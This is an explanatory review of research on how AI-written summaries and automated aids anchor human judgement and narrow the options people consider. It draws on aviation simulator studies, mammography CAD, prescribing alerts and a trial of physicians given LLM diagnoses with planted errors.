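# How AI-generated summaries anchor human judgement and narrow the alternatives decision-makers consider

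## How a summary enters a decision

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it, and one of its most common uses is summarising documents. A user gives it a report, a patient's notes or a page of search results, and it returns a paragraph or two. Many decision-makers now read the summary before the longer documents, or instead of them. Research on the consequences deals mainly with anchoring and narrowing. Anchoring occurs when a value or view that a person saw earlier pulls their judgement towards it more than its information justifies. Narrowing occurs when the model's output causes a person to examine fewer or less varied alternatives before choosing. These effects don't establish that decisions get worse, since a summary also saves time and may give a busy reader a fact they would otherwise have missed.

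The concern is older than language models. Psychologists studying pilots, and later physicians, used the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and checking information oneself. Much of their research concerned alarms and recommendations. A recommendation is machine output that names the option to choose or the answer to give. A summary is a short text that a language model makes from longer source material, and it may or may not include a recommendation. Few experiments test summaries directly, so it helps to understand how a summary could influence a choice before asking how much it does.

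### Where people meet machine-written summaries

Since 2024 Google has placed a generated summary, which it calls an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 American adults through March 2025 and found an overview on about 18% of their Google searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the browsing of 1,065 people in January and February 2026 and found one on about 42% of queries. Growth probably explains part of the increase, but the samples may also contribute, because the 2025 panel was meant to represent the country and the 2026 participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers.

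Physicians have also taken up AI summaries quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians reported using AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024. The share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. Epic, which sells electronic patient record systems, has built a summariser into its product. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), which assessed an early version in San Diego, describes a national roll-out as under way.

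Amazon puts a short AI-written summary of customer reviews on product pages so that shoppers can see the common themes before they read the reviews. In *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?*, Li, Li and colleagues model mathematically two ways such a summary can help shoppers. It can reduce the effort of reading reviews, and it can let people buy on better information. Office software also summarizes reports, email threads and meeting transcripts, and the following example is set in an office.

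### Four suppliers and a 40-page file

Suppose a committee must choose one of four suppliers, A to D. The members receive a 40-page file, with about ten pages on each supplier, and a one-page summary written by a language model. Most of the summary is praise for B. It also compares B with A on price and delivery time, includes a single line about C, and omits D. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, and none recommends a supplier.

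What happens next forms a chain:

source material → summary → judgement → options considered → choice

A summary can leave out information from the file or change its tone. The ten pages about D are left-out information, meaning that the source material contains them and the summary does not. If a reference in the file calls B's deliveries "acceptable" and the summary calls them "dependable", that is a framing shift, a change of tone or emphasis between the source material and its summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes more generally that a model can alter, omit or add information as it carries out a task. One of the physicians who tried the Epic tool for Kahl and colleagues described a summary that left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had processed included it. These problems don't depend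 on any weakness in the reader, since even a perfectly rational committee member who saw only the one-page summary would know nothing about D.

Anchoring and order effects can both influence the judgement a reader forms from a summary. Through anchoring, members who first read about B in a good light may rate it higher than the facts on the page warrant. An order effect is a difference in judgement that comes only from when or where the same content appears. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested mock search pages and found that a summary at the top of the page shifted people's attitudes somewhat more than the same kind of summary in the middle.

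However, AI-generated summaries do not always sway judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot gathered and assessed information before patients saw a specialist, so its output was closer to a recommendation than to a plain summary. When the investigators checked the physicians' notes for signs of that output, a statistical classifier could barely tell the assisted group's notes from the others. The two groups also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. These comparisons can miss changes that are small or that vary from case to case, but they are evidence against wholesale copying.

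A person's judgement then affects which alternatives they examine before choosing. A member who already thinks B excellent has less reason to open the file at page 31. A summary can also narrow the options without first changing judgement, since a member who has never heard of D may not know that there is anything on page 31 to read. The evidence for this narrowing is mixed. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes experiments in which people who used AI search asked for and took in a narrower set of views than people with ordinary result pages. But *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which users given summaries of guest reviews moved away from reading detailed reviews and explored more hotels. Reading less of the source material therefore doesn't always mean examining fewer options,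 and these users seem to have spent the time they saved looking at more hotels.

In the final step, from options to choice, people pick only from what they have considered, but more consideration need not mean more purchases. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling site in Asia. In one comparison, two groups saw a review summary covering both the strengths and the weaknesses of a car, but only one group's summary was labelled "AI-Generated". The group that saw the label requested dealer appointments at a higher rate (2.97% against 2.51%) but bought cars at a lower rate (0.05% against 0.10%). The purchase rates are based on only 38 and 70 sales, so the size of the drop is uncertain. This comparison tested the effect of the label, not the summary, but it suggests that results from one stage of a decision are not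 a safe basis for inferring the next.

### How a summary steers without recommending

The one-page summary influences committee members without recommending a supplier, through what it includes and how much space it gives each one. If it said "Choose B", a member could disagree, ask for reasons, or check the recommendation against the file, and an experimenter could count how often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. The summary gives B most of the space and compares it only with A, so a member who starts from the summary will naturally ask whether B is better than A, which is a narrower question than which of the four suppliers is best. C gets a single line, which suggests there is little to say about it, although the file has ten pages on C.

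This makes a misleading summary harder to catch than a mistaken recommendation. If the machine recommended B and B had gone bankrupt, some page of the file would contradict the advice, but nothing in the file contradicts a summary that simply omits D. Drawing on their physicians' comments, Kahl and colleagues likewise consider missing information harder to detect than invented information.

In practice, many texts both summarise information and recommend a decision. The United States Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which medical software it regulates, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes patient data summaries in a list of forms of clinical decision support, alongside alerts and diagnostic aids. The list goes back to a 2014 report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) cites an example from the guidance in which software turns a radiologist's findings into a summary for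 the report, including "a specific diagnostic recommendation" for the physician to review and revise. The agency says it would not enforce the rules for medical devices against such software. Combining a summary with a recommendation makes experiments harder to interpret, because a physician who agrees with the text may be responding to the recommended diagnosis, to the selection of findings, or to both.

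### Three questions that come apart

The committee's decision raises three separate questions: whether its estimate of B moved too far (anchoring), whether anyone looked at D (narrowing), and whether the choice was good (decision quality). Decision quality is judged by a standard independent of the machine's output. Here, the good choice is the supplier that costs least over the whole contract, including the cost of late deliveries. All eight combinations of answers are possible, so a committee that overrates B and ignores D under the summary's influence may still choose well.

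| Estimate of B too high? | Anyone looked at D? | Good choice? | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Members overrate B, check D, find D dearer and choose B, which is the cheapest of the four even on a sober estimate. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Members read about D, but their inflated view of B prevails and they pass over D, the cheapest. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Members overrate B and never open D's pages. B happens to be the cheapest. |
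| Yes | No | No | Members overrate B and never open D's pages. D was the cheapest. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Members judge B fairly, turn to D's pages and choose D, the cheapest. |
| No | Yes | No | Members judge B fairly but misread D's delivery terms and choose D. A was the cheapest. |
| No | No | Yes | B deserves the praise, members give it no more credit than that, and it is the cheapest. |
| No | No | No | Members judge B fairly and rightly prefer it to A. D, which nobody examined, was the cheapest. |

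In the bottom row, nobody on the committee reasoned badly about B and a test would find no anchoring, yet the organisation overpays throughout the contract. In the third row, its members overrated one supplier and overlooked another, but an auditor who looked only at the result would praise the committee.

Nobody looked at D, but this shows narrowing only if the summary caused the neglect. Forty pages is a lot for a committee to read at the end of an afternoon, and without a summary the members might have stopped at page 20, knowing A and B well and C and D not at all. In that case, the summary would not have reduced the attention D received, and its one line on C would have told the members about an option they would otherwise have missed.

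### Comparing people with and without a summary

No one can observe the same committee making the same decision both with and without the summary. Researchers therefore use a randomised comparison, in which chance decides who sees the summary, so that the groups differ systematically in nothing else. The control group, which does not see the summary, provides the baseline.

People click fewer search results when Google shows an AI overview, and a randomised experiment suggests that the overview is the cause. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. But Google shows overviews more often for long queries and for questions, and people who type those might click less anyway. The difference remained after a statistical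 adjustment for such features, but the researchers decline to call it causal. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned people to use Google as usual (the control group) or with a browser extension that hid the overviews. On queries that would trigger an overview, the control group made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid results, and the group with overviews hidden made 0.61. The groups behaved alike on other queries, as one would expect if the overview was the cause. Agarwal and Sen reported the reduction as 38% in their April draft and as 39.8% in a separate account of the experiment.

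Clicks come in units that anyone understands. Ratings of a supplier or attitudes to a policy do not, and studies use different scales for them. Cohen's d, a standardised effect size, deals with this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores, the standard deviation:

d = (average with summary − average without) / standard deviation

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, with 2,004 participants, a summary that emphasised the benefits of something made attitudes towards it 0.375 scale points more favourable than in a control group that saw no summary. This is a d of 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 puts the average person who read the favourable summary at about the 60th percentile of those who read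 none. Summaries that emphasised harms moved attitudes about as far in the other direction (d = −0.27). Some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to the information in the summary, and separating that part from anchoring takes a further test.

An effect size also applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. UCLA's trial *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* randomly assigns 284 clinicians to work with or without chart summaries for 90 days. Its main outcome is how demanding the clinicians find their work. The exploratory outcomes include time in the record system, professional fulfilment and patients' ratings of their care. The registered description lists no measure of whether the clinicians' diagnoses or treatment decisions are correct, so the trial could show a large benefit for clinicians without showing whether they make better decisions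 for their patients.

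## Automation bias in aviation

By the 1990s, airliners carried computers that monitored the engines, fuel and route and alerted the crew to problems. The industry hoped these computers would reduce accidents, many of which investigators blamed on human error. Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied whether the computers also led to a new kind of error.

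The aids tested in the simulator gave alerts and recommendations rather than summaries. But every simulated event had a right answer that didn't depend on the aid, such as whether a gauge was in the red, so the investigators could count mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count when people read a summary and form an opinion.

### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term automation bias for two kinds of error that arise when people rely on automated cues instead of watchfully searching for information. Suppose an aircraft has a system that announces engine fires. The crew make an omission error if they miss a fire because the system didn't announce it. They make a commission error if the system announces a fire that doesn't exist and they shut down a healthy engine, although the temperature gauge reads normal. *Automation*,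 Skitka's 1998 report to NASA on five studies, counts this as a commission error whether the crew never looked at the gauge or looked and followed the system anyway.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that the operator trusts. A pilot who rarely checks the altimeter because the autopilot has always held altitude is complacent, even if no computer has offered any advice. Complacency overlaps with automation bias when an aid fails to report a problem, since the person who misses it has both relied on the aid and stopped monitoring. Parasuraman and Riley group such cases under "misuse" of automation, meaning overreliance that can result in monitoring failures or biased decisions.

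Researchers define automation bias differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors that follow wrong advice to automation bias and errors that follow missing advice to complacency. Their definition therefore excludes omission errors, whereas Mosier and Skitka count both omission and commission errors as automation bias. Two teams could observe the same pilot errors and report different amounts of automation bias.

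### Eighty students and 100 events

In the first experiment in Skitka's report, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a desktop program that NASA developed to imitate the monitoring and tracking work of an airline crew. They continuously used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight flights contained 100 of these map and gauge events.

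Half the students had an automated aid that announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended what to do. Skitka programmed it to fail on 12 of the 100 events. It missed six events that required a response, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. She told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student who noticed a conflict had no good reason to follow the aid.

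Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions; only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group had the higher total score. The table gives average correct responses, and the figures for the two kinds of failure are calculated from Skitka's error counts and totals.

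| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to report the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and removed about six on the events where it failed. If it failed often enough, it would reduce the total number of correct responses. Skitka's figures imply an effect size (d) of about 1.5 for the harm on unreported events, which is very large, and about 0.5 for the overall benefit.

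The journal version of the experiment can leave a different impression. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, state in their abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the published rates as 41% of unreported events missed with the aid against 3% without it, and about 65% of wrong instructions followed. It isn't true of all 100 events taken together. (The NASA report at one point puts the aided students' accuracy on the unreported events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leave 59%, in line with the published rate.)

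The scoring also makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were. Skitka counted any response to the six unreported events, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed. Only correct responses counted on the 88 ordinary events, where the unaided students scored 82%. But she applied the same rule to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It reported 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors. This agreement had a correlation of 0.44 with missed events and 0.66 with wrong instructions followed.

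Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer wrong instructions (r = −0.44). In her commentary, Skitka describes the opposite relationship, as if students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the coefficient in her table is negative. Suspicion may not have caused students to follow fewer wrong instructions, because those who kept checking the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

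### A second crew member and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, so one might be expected to catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. She told some crews that they could check its instructions and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every instruction.

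Across all conditions, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Pairs did no better than students working alone, and the word "Verify" made no detectable difference. Crews ordered to check followed 3.31 wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those only allowed to check, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explaining the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, but nothing reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's journal article on the crew experiment reports the same pattern.

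The explanation may have helped with only one kind of error because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a student who has learned to be wary can check it when it arrives. When the aid fails to report an event, nothing prompts the student to check. The student can catch the event only by watching the gauges all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

The result for pairs needs some caution. The student in the co-pilot's role had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A colleague with nothing to do but watch the gauges might have caught more. Skitka also discusses "social loafing", the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share a task. If each student left some of the watching to the other, the pair might not have checked much more than one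 person would alone.

### Failing to look or choosing to disbelieve

The simulator couldn't show why students followed wrong instructions. A student might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked, seen the conflict and trusted the computer more. Skitka calls the second possibility discounting and considered it more worrying. If people disbelieved accurate gauges merely because a computer contradicted them, putting the gauges in front of them would not help.

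She tried to separate the two explanations with three vignette studies, in which participants judge written cases instead of real ones. In the first, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student then decided which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the case. The versions varied the distance to the nearest airport and stated how often the computer and the gauges were right: 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. (Parts of the report give the highest level as 99%.)

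Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, where zero would mean no overall preference. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they divided about evenly. The distance to the airport made no difference. One cluster of students leaned somewhat towards the computer and another towards the gauges, but there was no general habit of disbelieving the gauges.

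The other two vignettes concerned a possibly overheating car (69 students) and a possibly overheating nuclear reactor (61 students). Again there was no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 and 0.04. But here one source indicated a problem that called for action while the other indicated none, and students tended to side with the source that called for action. In the reactor case, the average was 0.36 in the computer's favour when the computer recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 in the gauges' favour when the gauges indicated that one was needed. Students were also more inclined to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one.

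This preference for action may explain why students in the simulator followed some of the 3.92 wrong instructions. The aid always told them to do something, while the gauges generally implied that they should do nothing or something else. A warning light or a human colleague might have produced some of the same errors.

Skitka concludes that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look at the gauges, but the evidence for this is indirect. Students in her vignettes didn't need to look, because the page gave them the computer's message and the gauge readings, with the exact reliability of each. The studies therefore show that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when both are laid out for them. They don't show where a student in the simulator was looking when a wrong instruction appeared. A student might also have looked at a gauge without taking in the reading, and the vignettes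 can't show that either.

### Professional pilots

The students had only two five-minute practice runs before the experiment, so trained pilots might have done better. Mosier and colleagues tested pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens display much of the information that older aircraft show on separate dials. The pilots flew simulator scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

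One such event was a false engine fire warning. Aviation Today describes pilots receiving it on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Investigators had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

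Memory may explain part of the contradiction. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely recalls a second sign of fire will see no conflict between the rule and what they did. Investigators who rely on interviews may therefore hear honest reports of checks that never happened.

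Aviation Today also offers a more sympathetic explanation. A pilot who has not been following events closely may suspect that the computer has noticed something they missed, which reflects self-doubt more than trust in the machine. The magazine cites a separate experiment in which 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

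Mosier and colleagues varied how far they held pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this association only when they went back over the data, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

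### The role of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single model, based on the limits of attention, to explain both. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated system for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

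Their explanation is roughly that an operator has more to watch than anyone can watch continuously, and so gives less attention to a system that has been reliable and more to tasks that no machine is doing. Usually nothing goes wrong, which rewards the neglect, and over time the operator checks less and less, a development the literature calls "learned carelessness". If the system then fails to report a problem, the operator misses it (an omission error). If it gives a wrong instruction, the operator hasn't taken in the information that contradicts it (a commission error). When the operator does notice a failure, they trust the system less and watch it more closely for a while.

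On this account, automation bias and complacency are overlapping results of the same process, so where to draw the line between them matters less. The account fits much of what Mosier and Skitka found. Students stopped favouring the computer once the vignettes showed them the competing information directly. A second crew member with arithmetic to do had little attention to spare. Professional training did not prevent errors, as one would expect if the cause is limited attention rather than a lack of skill.

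Two results fit the attention explanation less well. If students withdrew attention from the gauges because the joystick task needed it, those with the aid should have done better at the joystick task. Skitka found no significant difference, and the aided students rated the work as equally hard. Either they turned their attention to something she didn't measure, or they made less effort to monitor. Attention also doesn't easily explain the preference for action, which appeared in vignettes that gave students all the information.

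### From a gauge to a 40-page file

A committee member with a one-page summary and a 40-page file is in some ways like a student with the aid, because both have a quick, usually reliable cue and a fuller source they could consult. A member who never considers supplier D because the summary omits it has made something close to an omission error. The comparison is weaker for commission errors, since a summary without a recommendation gives no instruction to follow. The nearest equivalent is accepting a statement that the file contradicts, such as a claim that supplier B delivers in two weeks when the file lists four.

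The findings on omission errors are more discouraging for users of summaries. In the crew experiment, even students who knew that the aid might fail to report events still missed them. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" could lead a reader to question a sentence in a summary, but it doesn't show them where in the file to look for something important that the summary might have left out. This is an inference, since no aviation experiment tested such a warning on a summary.

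Checking the summary takes much longer than checking the aid in the simulator. A student could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always accurate and always on the screen, and had little excuse for not doing so. At two minutes a page, a committee member needs 80 minutes to check the summary against the whole file. Relying on the summary without checking it, which would count as bias in the simulator, may therefore be reasonable even if the member occasionally misses something, depending on how good the summary is and how much is at stake.

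But people are also likely to check less when checking takes more effort. If Skitka is right that the main problem is failing to look, that problem should be worse when looking takes an hour. The member would also have fewer chances than a pilot to discover a failure. A pilot who misses a fault may soon notice the aircraft behaving oddly, but a committee that chooses B without opening D's pages may never learn that D was cheaper. By Parasuraman and Manzey's reasoning, each decision after which nobody notices a mistake would make the next check less likely.

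The two settings also have different baselines. Students working without the aid noticed 97% of the events it would have failed to report, so the aid accounts for nearly all of the aided group's extra misses. Few committees would take in 97% of a 40-page file even without a summary, so the simulator's miss rates can't be used to estimate how much a summary causes people to miss.

Each event in Skitka's simulator also had one correct response, while the committee has to compare four suppliers. A flight-planning experiment in which 30 pilots had alternative routes to consider is closer to the committee's decision.

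## Automation bias in medicine

A patient's symptoms often fit several diagnoses, so a doctor's problem is usually more like the supplier committee's than the pilot's problem with a gauge. Doctors also use automated aids that are sometimes wrong. In a systematic review also titled *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) gathered research from healthcare and other fields on how often and how badly people over-rely on such aids. Most of the studies they reviewed found that clinical software improved performance overall, but the reviewers thought people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

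Automation bias can affect how patients are treated. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infections, cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

In the main experiments, the aids marked X-rays, warned about prescriptions, or suggested a rating or a diagnosis. None of them produced a summary.

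### Marks on mammograms

In breast screening, trained film readers examine X-ray images called mammograms and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that might show cancer but doesn't recommend a decision, so the film reader must judge what the marked areas are. CAD is closer to the committee's one-page summary than to an engine fire warning in that it draws attention to some parts of the material and away from others.

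A British trial tested a computer-aided detection (CAD) product, R2 ImageChecker, with 50 film readers, 30 of them consultant radiologists. Each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change the share of cancers recalled (sensitivity) or the share of healthy women not recalled (specificity).

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happened when CAD missed a cancer. The trial included only about 16 such cases, so they assembled a new set of 60, including 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had failed to mark. (Their abstract gives the proportion of missed cancers as half.) They kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the trial so that the film readers would not notice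 how often CAD was failing.

Twenty film readers from the trial examined the new set with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers. They did particularly badly on the cancers that CAD had not marked. Either the missing marks had misled them or these cancers were hard for anyone to see. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other film readers to examine the same cases without CAD. This group recalled significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for those that CAD had missed.

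The researchers did not randomly assign film readers to work with or without CAD, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. But their qualifications don't explain the gap. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so one might have expected the group with CAD to do better.

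The result is more surprising because the researchers told film readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. Some readers may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it when they found no mark there. Others may have examined the films less carefully because they knew the marks would follow. Later research found a similar effect. *The message matters* cites experiments in which correct marks reduced the number of missed cancers, but people missed more cancers when CAD failed than when they had no CAD.

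### Film readers who gained and lost

An average effect of zero can hide a gain for some people and a loss for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the British trial's data to look for this. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of film readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each film reader's skill, also without CAD, as:

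skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and correctly clears 80% of healthy women scores 0.6, and one who recalls women at random scores zero. The 50 film readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the CAD marks. They took the difference between the two estimates as the effect of CAD.

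CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled film readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). On average, each of the six missed about two more of the harder cancers, while each of the 44 found less than one more of the easier ones. Because the less skilled group was much larger, it gained about 32 correct recalls in total, while the six lost 13.

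The loss among the best film readers is uncertain because it rests on six people and the researchers set the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data. They also identified the best film readers by their scores without CAD. Luck probably raised some of those scores, and a lucky scorer tends to do worse next time with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because skill and sensitivity without CAD were not significantly correlated. But the correlation was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), so this is only weak reassurance. The original trial team had looked for a difference between more and less able film readers and found none.

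### Benefit and harm from the same alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) compared correct and wrong alerts with no alerts. They gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine written cases, each with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated five of the nine possible prescribing errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

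In three cases, the software warned students about the unsafe drug. In another three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one instead. In the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference within the software. The researchers told them the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always check.

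| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the unsafe drug | Cases in which students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The middle column shows omission errors and the last shows commission errors. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts prevented about 41 omission errors per 100 cases and wrong alerts added about 29. (Lyell and colleagues describe the latter as "28.7% more" missed errors, meaning percentage points.) If only omission errors mattered, the software would do more good than harm if it was right in more than about 41% of cases. If withholding a safe drug counts as equally bad, it would have to be right in about two-thirds of cases. These thresholds assume that students would respond to alerts in the same way however often the software failed, but they would probably check less reliable software more.

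The wrong alerts combined two failures, a false warning and a missing one, and Lyell and colleagues didn't test them separately. This makes the 77.8% harder to interpret. A student who had just dealt with the false warning may have thought they had found the problem in that case and stopped looking, so some of the extra omission errors may have come from the false warning rather than the missing one.

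Some students also overrode correct alerts, often because the patient already took the drug or it treated the patient's condition. The students had trouble recognising correct alerts as well as incorrect ones.

### Wrong ratings and wrong diagnoses

Unlike an alert, which warns of a possible problem, a suggested rating or diagnosis gives the doctor an answer to accept or reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that tested how radiologists respond to suggested ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility,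 but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was incorrect. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

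In a trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians respond to wrong diagnoses from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the ChatGPT-4o recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

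The trial randomly assigned physicians to two groups. One group received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that support and oppose each one, the final choice and sensible next steps.

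The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The raw differences were smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points, so the estimated size of the harm depends partly on the adjustment.

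The trial's averages probably understate the harm an error does in the case that contains it. They seem to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the flawed cases was about twice the average. The averages also include physicians who were offered flawed advice but never consulted it.

The comparison group also received AI advice, which Qazi and colleagues call error-free and the registration describes as containing no deliberate errors. The trial therefore measures how much the planted errors worsened physicians' performance, not whether physicians would have done better without AI.

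The prescribing experiment shows that the estimated harm from wrong advice depends heavily on the comparison group. If Lyell and colleagues had compared wrong alerts only with correct ones, the wrong alerts would have appeared to add 69.5 omission errors per 100 cases. Compared with no alerts, they added 28.7. The other 40.8 were errors that students would have made without the software and that a correct alert would have prevented. The 14.0-point difference in Pakistan may likewise combine harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the two cannot be separated without an unaided group. Physicians in the flawed-advice group might even have done better than unaided physicians, since half of the recommendations they received contained no planted errors. Dratsch's comparison of right and wrong suggestions has the same limitation.

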